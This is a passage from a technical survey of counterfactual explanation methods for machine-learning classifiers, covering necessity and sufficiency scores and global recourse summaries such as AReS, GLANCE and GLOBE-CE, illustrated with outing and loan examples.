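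*A unified framework for evaluating the robustness of machine-learning interpretability* (2026) uses these scores to judge explanations of models for prospect risking, in which geologists estimate whether a site is worth drilling. The 2021 study also compared whole feature rankings from different methods, which is relevant to how much a count depends on the counterfactual generator.

### When changing one thing changes another

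Both scores assume that one feature can change while the others stay the same, but in people's lives a change in one feature often changes others. Someone who gets a degree may earn more as a result, and a model that ignores degrees might then approve their loan because of the higher income.

Galhotra, Pradhan and Salimi (2021), in *Explaining Black-Box Algorithms Using Probabilistic Contrastive Counterfactuals*, include these knock-on effects. Their system, LEWIS, compares two values of a feature, x and x′, using definitions that the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed for causes in general:

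- necessity: among people who have x and a favourable decision, the probability that the decision would have been unfavourable with x′
- sufficiency: among people who have x′ and an unfavourable decision, the probability that it would have been favourable with x
- necessity and sufficiency together: across everyone, the probability that the decision would be favourable with x and unfavourable with x′

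Kommiya Mothilal and colleagues call a value sufficient if keeping it preserves the present decision, but in LEWIS a value is sufficient if giving it to people who lack it produces the decision they want. An analyst can calculate LEWIS scores for a whole population, for a group such as women under 30, or for one person.

In the outing example, x is a hot day and x′ a freezing one, any outing other than the cinema counts as favourable, and the nine records are assumed to be equally likely. All three hot cases avoid the cinema. If those days had been freezing, two of the three friends would have gone there, so the necessity of heat is 67 per cent. Two of the freezing cases lead to the cinema, and a hot day would have changed both to a favourable outing, so the sufficiency of heat is 100 per cent. The combined score is 67 per cent, because the climber and the reader go to the cinema on a freezing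 day but not on a hot one, while the skier avoids it on both.

Nobody observes what would have happened to a real person under the other value. Galhotra and colleagues therefore need a causal diagram, which shows which features influence which others. To get exact scores from data, they also need monotonicity, the assumption that moving from x′ to x never turns a favourable decision into an unfavourable one. If there are also no hidden common causes, the combined score is the difference between the favourable rates under the two values.

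Monotonicity can fail badly, as it does for mild and freezing weather. The choice between them matters for two friends out of three, because mild weather gets the climber to the mountain and sends the skier to the cinema, and freezing weather does the opposite. The true combined score for mild over freezing is 33 per cent. But a third of the mild cases and a third of the freezing cases avoid the cinema, so the difference in rates is zero and the choice appears not to matter. An analyst with only past records would miss the effect, which is easy to see by querying the model directly.

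Anadiotis, in *Reproducibility Report for ACM SIGMOD 2021 Paper*, reproduced most of the system's published results in full and found that the small numerical differences did not affect the conclusions. But rerunning the experiments can't show that the causal diagrams were right.

Whether an analyst needs the diagram depends on what the summary is for. An auditor who wants to know if a model uses race should change only the race column, because the question is about the model. An adviser telling people how to get a loan needs the diagram to work out what else will change when they follow the advice.

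### Groups of features

A feature may have no effect alone but a large effect in combination with others. In case 3 of the outing example, neither mild weather nor climbing is enough alone to avoid the cinema, but the two together are. Single-feature scores miss this, so Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021) score sets of features in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*. They also object to Kommiya Mothilal and colleagues' assumption that features are independent, and to a remark by Galhotra and colleagues that non-causal uses of necessity and sufficiency are "incorrect and misleading". Watson and colleagues' framework allows both causal and non-causal uses.

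They define a factor c as any condition that a record may or may not meet, such as "the day is hot". For an outcome y, they measure

PS(c, y) = P(the output is y, given that c holds)

PN(c, y) = P(c holds, given that the output is y)

The analyst chooses which records to use when calculating PS and PN. They are the same as precision and recall, the usual measures of a classifier's accuracy, applied to the rule "if c, then y". Across the nine outings, the rule "if it is hot, then not the cinema" has a PS of 100 per cent, because none of the outings on hot days is to the cinema. Its PN is 60 per cent, because three of the five outings to places other than the cinema are on hot days.

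This PN does not measure but-for necessity. A closer measure is the share of days that aren't hot that lead to the cinema, which is four of six, or 67 per cent. In strict logic the two readings are equivalent, because if every outing that avoids the cinema is on a hot day, then every other day leads to the cinema. With exceptions, they give different numbers, so a report that gives "necessity" as a percentage has to specify which reading it uses.

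Their algorithm, LENS, looks for the smallest factors whose PS reaches a threshold τ, then counts how many of the y outcomes they cover together. With τ at 100 per cent, it would find three ways to avoid the cinema: a hot day, a mild day with a climber, and a freezing day with a skier. Together they cover all five outings. With τ at 60 per cent, it would find "hot", "climbing" and "skiing", which cover the same five outings and are easier to remember but sometimes wrong.

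On German credit data, Watson and colleagues compared the best LENS set of each size from one to nine with the same number of top features from SHAP. LENS had the higher PS at every size, averaged over 50 cases. This was likely, since LENS selects sets by PS. Still, the result shows that SHAP's top five features, for example, are not necessarily the five that best secure a prediction. A test on 100 cases against Anchors, an earlier method that searches for sufficient conditions, is more informative because both methods had the same target, a PS of at least 90 per cent. Anchors missed that target on 14 per cent of cases and LENS on none.

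The drawback is that LENS has to try every set of features. Ten features have 1,023 non-empty sets, and 20 have more than a million. To analyse spam emails, the researchers had to test ten parts of each message, such as the sender's address and the subject line, instead of individual words. They don't consider this a great loss, because they think people couldn't use an explanation with dozens of parts anyway.

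### Rules without exceptions

Amgoud and Cooper take "necessary" and "sufficient" literally, so a single exception refutes a claim. They give a class-wide version of each.

A global necessary reason for a class is still a non-empty set of feature values that all records in the class share, such as hot weather for the class "beach".

A global sufficient reason against a class is a set of feature values such that any record containing all of them gets a different class. Hot weather is a global sufficient reason against the cinema. For a refused applicant, a global sufficient reason against refusal would be a set of facts that guarantees approval whatever else is in the application.

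In terms of precision and recall, a global necessary reason has a PN of exactly 100 per cent over all possible records, and a global sufficient reason has a PS of exactly 100 per cent for avoiding the class.

The mountain example shows how much this differs from the scores. Only two of the nine cases lead to the mountain: a mild day with a climber and a freezing day with a skier. Changing only the temperature sends the friend elsewhere in all four trials, and so does changing only the activity. Both features therefore have a necessity of 100 per cent, even on the test that requires every new value to work. Scores this high would lead one to expect a strong rule about what the mountain requires.

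The mountain has no global necessary reason, because the two cases share no temperature and no activity. Each case depends completely on both of its values, but those values differ between the cases. Changing more features can also work less well than changing fewer. If the weather turns from mild to freezing and the friend skis instead of climbing, both features have changed but the outing is still to the mountain.

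The same could happen at a bank that approves only salaried applicants with short loans and self-employed applicants with long ones. Changing either the loan length or the type of employment alone would get any approved applicant rejected, yet no particular loan length or type of employment is required of everyone. A high necessity score therefore shows that a feature matters for the people in the sample, but only a global necessary reason supports a claim like "nobody gets a loan without this".

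### Why some class-wide explanations can't exist

Amgoud and Cooper prove that the mountain's problem is general. They list nine properties one might want from a method that produces counterfactual explanations, which they call axioms, and work out which can hold together for every classifier. These five matter most for statements about a class:

| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Success | Every case gets at least one explanation |
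| Non-triviality | No explanation is empty |
| Equivalence | Cases with the same output get the same explanations |
| Feasibility | An explanation uses only values the case already has |
| Novelty | An explanation uses only values the case lacks |

Equivalence makes an explanation apply to a whole class. Feasibility suits explanations of what a person would have to lose or change, and novelty suits explanations of what a person would have to gain.

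No method can satisfy success, non-triviality, equivalence and feasibility for every classifier. The two mountain cases prove this. Equivalence requires them to have the same explanation, and feasibility requires that explanation to consist of values both cases have. The cases share no values, so the explanation must be either empty, which violates non-triviality, or missing, which violates success.

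Replacing feasibility with novelty doesn't help. Take a classifier with two yes/no features that gives the same output to (yes, yes) and (no, no). A shared explanation would have to use values that both records lack, but together the two records contain every possible value. So a bank can't be sure of finding one explanation for all refused applicants that consists entirely of things they have, or one that consists entirely of things they lack. It may still find one for a particular model, because the theorems only rule out a method that always works. The beach example shows that finding one is easy for some classes.

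Global sufficient reasons avoid both results because they may mix values a case has with values it lacks. One global sufficient reason against the cinema is a freezing day with a friend who likes skiing. In case 3 the day is already freezing, so only the friend's liking for skiing is new. These reasons always exist, since in the worst case one can list complete records that get another output, but such a list hardly summarizes the model. Amgoud and Cooper count eight global sufficient reasons against the beach, six of which are complete records, and one necessary reason for it. They argue that people would prefer necessary reasons, which are shorter and fewer, when there are any.

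Even the guarantee that sufficient reasons exist depends on every record having the same columns. *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations* (Weinbauer, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) studies explanations that identify a part of the input that ensures its label. The whole record always ensures its label in a table, but a whole text may not, because a longer text can contain it and have a different label. For example, the review "great" is positive but "not great" is negative, so even the entire first review is not sufficient for a positive label. The paper reports such pairs in nine of ten datasets of molecules, proteins, peptides and reviews.

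### Checking a strict rule

Anyone can check an individual counterfactual by running the model on it once. A rule about every possible record is much harder to check, because 20 yes/no features already give more than a million possible records, and 200 give far too many to try.

Amgoud and Cooper analyse classifiers that can be written as a logical formula over yes/no features. Deciding whether a proposed global necessary or sufficient reason is correct is co-NP-complete. This means that an exception is easy to confirm once found, but no known method can always establish quickly that there are none. Finding a global reason from scratch is NP-hard, so no fast general method is known for that either.

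Such problems are somewhat easier in practice, because programs called SAT solvers often handle them well. A global necessary reason takes at most n solver runs, one for each value in a record from the class, to check whether any member of the class lacks that value. A global sufficient reason takes one run, since any record with a different output is enough.

A SAT solver needs the formula, however, which an outside auditor of a black box doesn't have. The auditor can only try records and look for exceptions. If 3,000 random records from a class all have a clean repayment history, we can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about one in 1,000 members of the class lack one. This bound is useful, but it doesn't prove the strict rule that every member has one.

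### Averaging the strict tests

Strictness also tends to make explanations long. In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) define a global sufficient reason differently from Amgoud and Cooper, as a set of features whose values determine the output for every record. In the outing example, neither temperature nor activity does this alone, so the only such set contains both features, which explains nothing. Bassan, Huang and Katz note that the strict definition often leads to sets that include nearly every feature.

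Their alternative is an average. Draw a record at random, keep its values for a chosen set of features S, redraw the rest, and see how often the output stays the same:

v(S) = the average over records x of Pr(f(z) = f(x), given that z has the same values as x on S)

If v(S) is at least some threshold δ, the set is good enough. With the nine outings equally likely, the results are:

| Features kept | Chance that the outing stays the same |
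|---|---|
| None | 36% |
| Activity | 41% |
| Temperature | 70% |
| Both | 100% |

The same table shows how often changing one feature changes the outing. Changing only the temperature means keeping only the activity, so it leads to a different outing 59 per cent of the time. Changing only the activity does so 30 per cent of the time. These figures are lower than the necessity scores partly because the redrawn value may be the same as the old one. They also cover all nine cases, not just the four that lead to the cinema.

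Averaging over the population makes the calculation easier, which is surprising given how hard the strict class-wide rules are to compute. For a single case, keeping an extra feature can make the output less stable. For example, the model picks the cinema for a skier on a mild day. If nothing is kept, a random record leads to the cinema 44 per cent of the time, but if skiing is kept, that falls to 33 per cent, because skiers often end up elsewhere. Bassan and colleagues prove that the average, v(S), never falls when S gains a feature.

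That permits a simple procedure, which starts with all the features and goes through them once, dropping each one if v stays at or above δ without it. One pass is enough because v can't rise as the set shrinks, so a feature that can't be dropped when it is tested can't be dropped later either. With δ at 70 per cent, the procedure drops activity and keeps temperature. Removing any feature from the final set would take v below δ, although testing the features in a different order might have led to a smaller set. For any model, including a neural network, the procedure takes a manageable amount of computation if the records come from a fixed dataset. The same task for a single case is NP-hard.

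The fixed dataset is also the weak point. *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (2026) argues that a small sample covers very little of the input space, so a set of features chosen on it may miss the model's real logic, especially interactions that appear only across a large part of that space. In the outing example, a sample without the freezing day and the skier would contain only one route to the mountain, so mild weather and climbing would both wrongly look like strict requirements for it.

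## Searching for a few changes that work for many people

Change frequencies and necessity scores identify a feature but not the value it should change to. In the outing example, 60 per cent of the single-feature counterfactuals for the four cinema cases changed the temperature. Changing it to hot avoids the cinema in all four cases, while changing it to mild or to freezing works in only one case each, but the percentage doesn't show this difference.

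An action such as "make it hot" states the new value, but nobody can control the weather. If only the activity can change, no single action works in all four cases. Taking up skiing avoids the cinema on the two freezing days, and taking up climbing avoids it on the two mild days, so the summary needs both actions.

Rawal and Lakkaraju and several later research teams build their summaries from changes like these, searching from the start for changes that suit the whole group. A list of everyone's own counterfactuals would help everyone, but it would be too long to read. Picking a few items from that list is also risky, because the best change for two people together may not be the best for either of them, so it may be missing from the list.

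### Coverage, cost and size

Kavouras, Psaroudaki and colleagues, in *GLANCE* (2026), judge a set of actions by three quantities:

- coverage: the share of people with the unfavourable decision for whom at least one action in the set works
- cost: the average, over the people covered, of the cheapest action in the set that works for them
- size: the number of actions in the set

Suppose four refused applicants would need £2,000, £3,000, £4,000 and £11,000 more in annual income to get a loan, and that the cost of a pay rise is simply its amount. Some possible summaries are:

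| Pay rises in the summary | Size | Coverage | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| £2,000 | 1 | 25% | £2,000 |
| £4,000 | 1 | 75% | £4,000 |
| £11,000 | 1 | 100% | £11,000 |
| £4,000 or £11,000 | 2 | 100% | £5,750 |
| £2,000, £3,000, £4,000 or £11,000 | 4 | 100% | £5,000 |

A single action can cover all four people only if it is the £11,000 pay rise that one of them needs. Adding a second action nearly halves the average cost. Listing all four pay rises minimises the cost, but that summary only repeats the four individual counterfactuals.

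The average cost leaves out anyone the summary fails to help, so it can be low because the summary helps few people. The £2,000 rise has the lowest cost in the table because it helps only the applicant closest to approval. Adding an action can therefore raise the average as well as lower it. If the summary starts with the £4,000 rise, adding a £2,000 option lowers the average to £3,333, and adding an £11,000 option raises it to £5,750 because a fourth person now counts.

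Kavouras and colleagues therefore avoid combining coverage and cost into one score. They limit each set to s actions and look for sets where any alternative that is better on coverage or cost is worse on the other. With s = 1, the £4,000 and £11,000 rises both qualify, and somebody has to decide whether covering the last applicant is worth the extra cost to the other three.

Kavouras and colleagues prove that choosing the s actions with the highest coverage from a given list is NP-hard, even if we ignore how difficult each action is. A list of 1,000 candidate actions contains about 41 billion different sets of four. In practice there is no complete list, because an action such as a pay rise can be any amount, so every method also needs a way to generate candidate actions.

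The measures of difficulty used in practice are also much cruder than pounds of income. Ley and colleagues divide the range of each numerical feature into ten bins and count one unit per bin moved, plus one unit for any change of category. Kavouras and colleagues do the same. On this scale, getting a telephone is as hard as changing your employment status. Ley and colleagues acknowledge the problem, but point out that modelling how hard each change is for each person might require an improper amount of private information.

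### Rules for subgroups

Rawal and Lakkaraju's method, AReS (short for Actionable Recourse Summaries), writes its summary as if-then rules on two levels. The outer rules describe subgroups, and the inner rules give the changes for people within them. For the cinema cases, with the weather fixed, a summary could be:

- If the day is freezing:
  - if the friend likes reading, then change to skiing
  - if the friend likes climbing, then change to skiing
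- If the day is mild:
  - if the friend likes reading, then change to climbing
  - if the friend likes skiing, then change to climbing

Each inner rule and its subgroup form a triple (q, c, c′), where q describes the subgroup, c gives the current feature values and c′ gives the new ones. c and c′ must include the same features and differ in at least one value. AReS counts this summary as four triples, although it contains only two actions, "take up skiing" and "take up climbing". A size limit of four is therefore much stricter for AReS than for a method that counts actions.

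AReS takes its conditions from the data, using an algorithm called apriori to find combinations of feature values that often occur together, such as "age at least 50 and female". In Rawal and Lakkaraju's experiments, a combination had to appear in at least 1 per cent of records. AReS then looks for triples that fit together, which is the slow part. Ley and colleagues describe it as a search through every choice of three items from the candidate list, which for 1,000 items is a billion possibilities.

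The analyst can also restrict the outer rules to particular features. A loan manager who wants to compare foreign workers with everyone else can allow only foreign-worker status in q, and AReS will produce separate rules for the two groups.

### What AReS rewards

AReS chooses the set of rules R that maximises a weighted sum of four terms:

λ₁ · (U₁ − incorrect(R)) + λ₂ · cover(R) + λ₃ · (U₃ − featurecost(R)) + λ₄ · (U₄ − featurechange(R))

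The U terms are upper limits that stop any part of the sum from going below zero. The other quantities are:

- incorrect: the number of people who match a rule but would still be refused after following it, added up over the rules
- cover: the number of people who match at least one rule
- featurecost: the difficulty of the features that each rule changes, added up over the rules
- featurechange: the size of those changes, counted in bins or categories and added up over the rules

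The method handles readability by limiting the size of the summary. In the experiments, a summary could have at most 20 triples and ten subgroups, and each rule could have at most seven conditions.

"Cover" here counts everyone a rule applies to, whether or not the change works, so it differs from coverage in Kavouras and colleagues' sense. Suppose a new rule matches 100 people whom no other rule matches, and gets 60 of them approved. It adds 100 to cover and 40 to incorrect. If λ₁ and λ₂ are equal, the net gain is 60, the number of people it helps. But if λ₂ is larger than λ₁, even a rule that helps nobody can raise the sum, provided the penalty for the changes it proposes is small enough. Rawal and Lakkaraju warn that AReS can report spurious recourse when the weights favour coverage far more than correctness.

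AReS sums its two cost terms over rules rather than people, so a rule that requires a difficult change counts once whether it applies to three applicants or 3,000. AReS therefore does not directly favor limiting difficult changes to small groups.

Finding the best set of rules is NP-hard, so AReS uses a local search, which repeatedly makes small improvements to a set of rules. With k limits on the rules, the search is guaranteed to reach at least 1/(k + 2 + 1/k + δ) of the highest possible sum, where δ is a small positive number. AReS has three limits, so it is guaranteed to reach just under 19 per cent of the highest possible sum.

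Rawal and Lakkaraju use the same ratio to bound the share of people who get a change that doesn't work, assuming that a working change exists for everyone. With a ratio of 19 per cent, the bound is about 81 per cent, which rules out very little. AReS did far better than this bound in most of their tests, but a bank would still have to check the rules against its own model.

### Asking experts which changes are harder

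AReS needs a difficulty score for every feature. Experts would struggle to put a number on how hard it is to raise one's income, but they can easily say that it is harder than opening a bank account. Rawal and Lakkaraju turn such comparisons into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which is a standard way of ranking things from pairwise contests:

pᵢⱼ = exp(βᵢ) / (exp(βᵢ) + exp(βⱼ))

Here pᵢⱼ is the share of comparisons in which experts judged feature i harder to change than feature j, and βᵢ and βⱼ are the two features' difficulty scores. If experts judge income harder to change than the number of accounts in 75 per cent of comparisons, income's score is higher by ln 3, or about 1.1.

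The comparisons determine only the differences between scores. Scores of 1.1 for income and 0 for accounts fit the answers, and so do 2.1 and 1. But AReS adds the scores of all the features a rule changes. With the lower pair of scores, changing the number of accounts adds nothing to the total, and with the higher pair it adds almost half as much as changing income. The overall level of the scores therefore affects whether one hard change counts as more difficult than two easy ones. The experts' answers don't determine this level, so it depends on the prior assumptions about the scores used in the estimate.

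Rawal and Lakkaraju simulated the experts' answers. For each pair of features, they randomly drew the probability that one was harder to change than the other. Their experiments therefore do not show that real experts' answers lead to sensible scores.

### One action per leaf

A person can match two AReS rules that recommend different changes, in which case AReS uses the rule with the better record of success. Such conflicts affected only 0.5 to 1.5 per cent of people in the experiments, but a decision tree prevents them entirely. *Counterfactual Explanation Trees* (Kanamori, Takagi and colleagues, 2022) uses a tree that sorts each person into exactly one end point, called a leaf, through a series of questions about their features. Everyone in a leaf is assigned the same action.

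For the cinema cases, the tree would need one question. If the day is freezing, the action is to take up skiing, and if it is mild, climbing. Friends in the same leaf always get the same advice, and the questions show why the advice differs between leaves.

Kanamori and colleagues learn the tree by computing a single effective action for many people at once and dividing people into leaves in a way that balances the actions' effectiveness against the tree's readability. More leaves allow better-fitting actions but make the summary longer. The method requires a lot of computation, and in Kavouras and colleagues' tests it had not finished after 20 hours on a large census dataset.

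A tree also assigns actions more rigidly than a list does. In an earlier version of GLANCE, a 2024 preprint, Kavouras and colleagues call summaries like trees and AReS rules "explicit" because they assign each person an action. An "implicit" summary is a list from which people choose the easiest action that works for them.

A tree can cover fewer applicants than a list of the same actions. Suppose a tree assigns employees the action of earning £4,000 more and self-employed people the action of earning £11,000 more. An employee who needs to earn £11,000 more would get an action that fails, even though the other leaf contains one that works. A list of the same two actions would cover that employee, but applicants would have to try each action on the model to find out which one works for them.

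### Grouping people who need similar changes

GLANCE produces a list. Its groups don't have to be describable by a few questions, so it can put very different people together if the same change would help them. The analyst chooses the number of starting clusters k, the number of candidate actions per cluster m and the final number of actions s. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Divide the refused applicants into k clusters of similar people.
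2. Work out the average member of each cluster, and use a generator such as DiCE to find m different actions that would get this average person approved.
3. Merge the two clusters with the smallest total distance d₁ + d₂, and pool their actions. The distance between the average members is d₁, and the distance between the average actions is d₂. Repeat until s clusters remain.
4. From each cluster's pool, keep the action that works for the most members.

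Step 3 is what distinguishes GLANCE from ordinary clustering. Suppose cluster A contains young employees who need higher incomes, B contains older self-employed people who also need higher incomes, and C contains young employees who have asked for too much money. The distances might be:

| Clusters | Distance between people (d₁) | Distance between actions (d₂) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 3 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
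| A and C | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| B and C | 3 | 4 | 7 |

Clustering only on people's features would merge A and C, and no modest action would then suit the whole cluster. GLANCE merges A and B because a pay rise helps both. Kanamori and colleagues had argued that clustering leads to poor group actions. Kavouras and colleagues agree that this is true of coarse clusters based only on people's features, but think that clustering on the actions as well solves the problem.

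Comparing average actions loses some information. A cluster whose two candidates are pay rises of £1,000 and £9,000 has the same average as one whose candidates are both about £5,000. The algorithm could instead use the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much one set of actions would have to shift to match the other. Kavouras and colleagues use averages because these are faster to compute.

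The average member in step 2 may also not correspond to any real person, especially when features are categorical, so an action that works for it may fail for many real members. Step 4 reduces this problem by testing every pooled action on the cluster's actual members, but it can only choose from the actions that step 2 produced.

Step 4 does not use cost to choose an action, so it would pick one that works for 100 per cent of a cluster at an average cost of 2.3 over one that works for 98 per cent at a cost of 1. Kavouras and colleagues chose this deliberately, because the right measure of cost depends on the setting. They also note that people can take a lower-cost action from another cluster if it works for them. Someone with a better measure of cost could change this step without changing the rest of the algorithm.

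The 2024 preprint called this algorithm C-GLANCE and also described a tree version, T-GLANCE, which the 2026 paper leaves out. T-GLANCE starts with everyone in one group, finds the most effective action for them, and splits the group where that improves the actions' coverage. Users choose which features it may split on, which helps an auditor or a bank that wants a policy for each region.

Its measure of improvement averages the coverage of the two new groups without weighting them by size. Suppose one action works for 80 of 100 people, and a split produces a group of 95 with 80 per cent coverage and a group of five with full coverage. The average is 90 per cent, which looks like a gain of ten percentage points, but the split has helped only one more person.

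### One direction, different distances

All the methods so far fix the size of each change, which is why the four loan applicants had to aim for £11,000 if the summary could have only one action. Ley and colleagues remove this restriction in GLOBE-CE. Everyone changes in the same direction, but each person goes only as far as they need to:

x′ = x + k · δ

The direction δ is the same for the whole group, and k is the smallest multiple of it that gets a particular person approved. If δ is "£1,000 more income", the four applicants have k values of 2, 3, 4 and 11. They need an average increase of £5,000, the same as with four separate actions.

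Ley and colleagues generate many random directions, all of size 2 on their scale. They apply each one to everybody and keep the one that gets the most people approved. GLOBE-CE then tries about 1,000 multiples of that direction, from 0 to 5, and records the smallest one that works for each person. The largest possible change therefore has a size of 10, equivalent to moving one numerical feature across its whole range. Ley and colleagues treat anything larger as unrealistic.

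One direction may not suit everyone, so GLOBE-CE can return several. It adds them one at a time, each time choosing the direction that helps the most people not yet covered. Ley and colleagues use up to three in their main tests.

Because k varies, the result is a curve instead of a single pair of numbers. Setting a limit on k and raising it gradually gives the coverage and average cost at each point. For the four applicants, the curve compares with a fixed pay rise as follows:

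| Coverage | Average cost with one fixed rise | Average cost with one direction |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | £2,000 | £2,000 |
| 50% | £3,000 | £2,500 |
| 75% | £4,000 | £3,000 |
| 100% | £11,000 | £5,000 |

The analyst can compute the curve first and then decide how much coverage is worth the cost, without choosing weights such as AReS's λ values in advance. The curve also shows where the difficult cases begin. Going from 75 to 100 per cent coverage adds only one person but raises the average cost from £3,000 to £5,000, because that person's own cost is £11,000.

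### Moving a category

A pay rise can be multiplied by three, but a change from "renting" to "owning" can't be multiplied directly, so GLOBE-CE uses one-hot encoding, which gives every category its own column. The column for the category that applies contains 1, and the others contain 0. After adding k · δ, the method picks the category whose column has the highest value.

In the outing example, temperature has columns for freezing, mild and hot. Suppose δ is (0, 0.5, 1). A freezing day is (1, 0, 0), and adding 1.5 times δ gives (1, 0.75, 1.5), so the day becomes hot. A mild day is (0, 1, 0), and the same addition gives (0, 1.75, 1.5), so it stays mild. Adding 2.5 times δ to the mild day gives (0, 2.25, 2.5), so it becomes hot too.

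So the multiple 1.5 is equivalent to the rule "if freezing, then hot", and 2.5 adds the rule "if mild, then hot". Ley and colleagues prove that this always happens. Let Δ be the category with the largest value in δ. A record in category i changes when

k · δᵢ + 1 < k · δ_Δ, or equivalently k > 1 / (δ_Δ − δᵢ)

The person's current category starts with an advantage of 1, so it changes only when k is large enough for category Δ to overcome that advantage. The person can't move to any other category, because Δ gains more than the others at every k. As k rises, the rules appear one by one, starting with those for the categories with the lowest values in δ, and none disappears.

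Every rule for a feature therefore ends in the same category, which limits what one direction can cover. In the cinema cases with the weather fixed, friends need to take up skiing on freezing days and climbing on mild ones, but one direction can lead to only one of these activities. It would cover two of the four cases however far it went, so GLOBE-CE would need a second direction.

### A rules chart for German Credit

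Ley and colleagues present the rules in the order in which they appear, and call the result a cumulative rules chart. Their example uses the German Credit data, which cover 1,000 applicants, and gives the categories as codes:

| Rule added | Total coverage | People added | Overall average cost | Average cost for those added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account status F2 becomes F4 | 33.5% | 33.5% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
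| Account status F3 becomes F4 | 36.0% | 2.5% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Account status F1 becomes F4 | 81.2% | 45.2% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Telephone F2 becomes F1 | 83.7% | 2.5% | 1.02 | 1.80 |
| Any other employment becomes F4 | 93.9% | 10.2% | 1.12 | 1.95 |

One change of account status is enough for 81.2 per cent of the refused applicants. The rules are cumulative, so applicants in the last row usually have to change both their account status and their employment, at an average cost of nearly 2. The overall average barely reflects this, rising only to 1.12. About 6 per cent of applicants have no working change by the end of the chart.

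A feature-importance score would also put account status first, but the chart also shows which status counts in an applicant's favour and how many people would benefit from changing to it. In the dataset's original coding, the fourth account status means having no current account. If the chart uses the same order, its main finding is that most refused applicants would be approved if they had no current account. That is useful to someone checking the model, but a bank is unlikely to want to advise its customers to close their accounts.

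### Is a direction a summary?

Kavouras and colleagues object that GLOBE-CE makes the problem easier by ignoring the size of the summary. They count each distance along a direction as a separate action, so the four pay rises are four "micro-actions". On COMPAS, a dataset about the risk of reoffending, they counted 67 actions in GLOBE-CE's default output. When they limited GLOBE-CE to three actions, its coverage fell sharply and its average cost rose. They also object that a direction has no clear end point, so it doesn't tell people how much they have to change.

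Ley and colleagues would reply that readers can take in a range of distances much more easily than a range of directions. "Earn between £2,000 and £11,000 more" is one idea, even if it stands for many amounts, and would be easier to remember than four unrelated changes.

An auditor who wants to know how far people are from approval learns more from the curve than from three fixed actions. A bank that wants to print advice in a leaflet needs definite amounts, because an applicant who reads "earn more" can't tell when to reapply. The bank could instead look up each applicant's k and send them a personal figure, but it would then be giving individual explanations again.

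### One method for a person, a group or everyone

Individual counterfactuals, fixed actions and scaled directions are closely related. Furman, Wielopolski and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Perspectives*, combine them in one formula. For person i in group g,

xᵢ′ = xᵢ + kᵢ · d_g

where d_g is the group's direction and kᵢ is the person's distance. Different restrictions on this formula give different kinds of explanation:

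| Number of directions | Distances | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One per person | fixed at 1 | individual counterfactuals |
| One | fixed at 1 | one action for everyone |
| One | free | one direction for everyone, as in GLOBE-CE |
| Between one and the number of people | free | one direction per group |

AReS has a similar property. With a single rule whose conditions describe one person completely, it searches for that person's own counterfactual. But Furman and colleagues can move gradually between the levels, and they don't have to form the groups before looking for changes. GLANCE's result depends on its starting clusters, whereas their method learns the groups, directions and distances together by minimising

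distance + λ · validity + λₚ · plausibility + λₛ · split membership + λₖ · spread over groups + λ_d · similarity of directions

They do this by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts every number slightly in the direction that lowers the total. A person's group can't change slightly, so during the search each person has weights that measure how much they belong to each group. The split-membership penalty is zero when all of a person's weight is on one group.

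The penalty on the spread over groups keeps the summary short. It is the entropy of the group sizes, divided by its maximum so that it runs from 0 to 1. With four groups available and eight people, it is 1 if every group has two people, 0.5 if two groups have four each, and 0 if everyone is in one group. A split of seven and one also uses two groups but scores only about 0.27. The penalty therefore favours one large group with a few exceptions over several groups of similar size.

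The validity penalty falls to zero once the wanted class leads every other class by a small margin, much like DiCE's hinge loss. Furman and colleagues give it the largest weight, 100,000, compared with 10,000 for each of the plausibility and grouping penalties and 10 for the similarity of directions. The search should therefore favor validity over almost everything else.

The plausibility penalty discourages shared changes that would give someone a combination of values that hardly ever occurs, such as a very high income with almost no work history. Coverage and cost don't measure this. Furman and colleagues train a second model, called a normalizing flow, to estimate how common any record is within the wanted class. They penalise counterfactuals whose estimate falls below a threshold, set so that a quarter of the real training records would also fall below it.

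The last and least important penalty is meant to keep the groups' directions different. For two directions at an angle θ, it is 1 − sin²θ, which is zero when they are at right angles and highest when they are identical or exactly opposite. It would therefore treat "borrow more" and "borrow less" as the same direction, even though they are opposite changes for an applicant.

Furman and colleagues applied the method to a dataset of homeowners seeking a credit line. They allowed only five features to change and restricted how each could change. For example, the number of accounts in good standing could only rise, and the share of available credit in use could only fall. The method found six groups of very different sizes. Some groups mainly needed more accounts in good standing, while others mainly needed to reduce their debts.

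Unlike the other methods, gradient descent needs a differentiable model, one whose output changes smoothly with its input, and access to the model's gradients. It works for a neural network but not for a random forest, and an outside auditor who can only submit records and see decisions couldn't use it.

### Molecules and other graphs

Some models classify graphs, which are sets of points (nodes) joined by links (edges). A molecule, for example, can be represented as a graph whose nodes are atoms and whose edges are chemical bonds. Graphs don't have a fixed set of columns, so there is no obvious way to apply a change like "add 5,000 to this feature" to all of them. One solution is to summarise the graphs that the inputs should be changed into, instead of the changes themselves.

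In *GCFX*, Hu and Liu (2026) look for a small set of counterfactual graphs such that most inputs are close to at least one of them. For a model that predicts whether molecules cause mutations, the summary would be a handful of molecules that the model classifies as harmless, each similar to many that it classifies as harmful. They measure closeness by graph edit distance, the number of additions, deletions and other edits needed to turn one graph into another. A counterfactual graph covers an input if the distance between them is at most a threshold.

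GCFX begins by training a neural network to produce candidates. One part of the network encodes the input graph with its actual class, and another encodes the same graph with the opposite class. The network replaces each node's code with the nearest entry in a learned codebook of local patterns and builds a graph from the result. Hu and Liu train it to reproduce the original graph when given the actual class, and to produce a similar graph that changes the prediction when given the opposite class. Each input can yield several candidates.

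GCFX then chooses K graphs from all the candidates. It starts with the one that scores highest on a combination of validity, coverage and the use of common codebook patterns. It adds the rest greedily, each time choosing the graph that covers the most inputs not yet covered.

Greedy selection avoids near-duplicates, since a second graph that covers the same inputs adds nothing, but it can miss the best set. Suppose there are ten molecules and three candidates:

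- P covers molecules 1 to 6
- Q covers molecules 1, 2, 3, 7 and 8
- R covers molecules 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10

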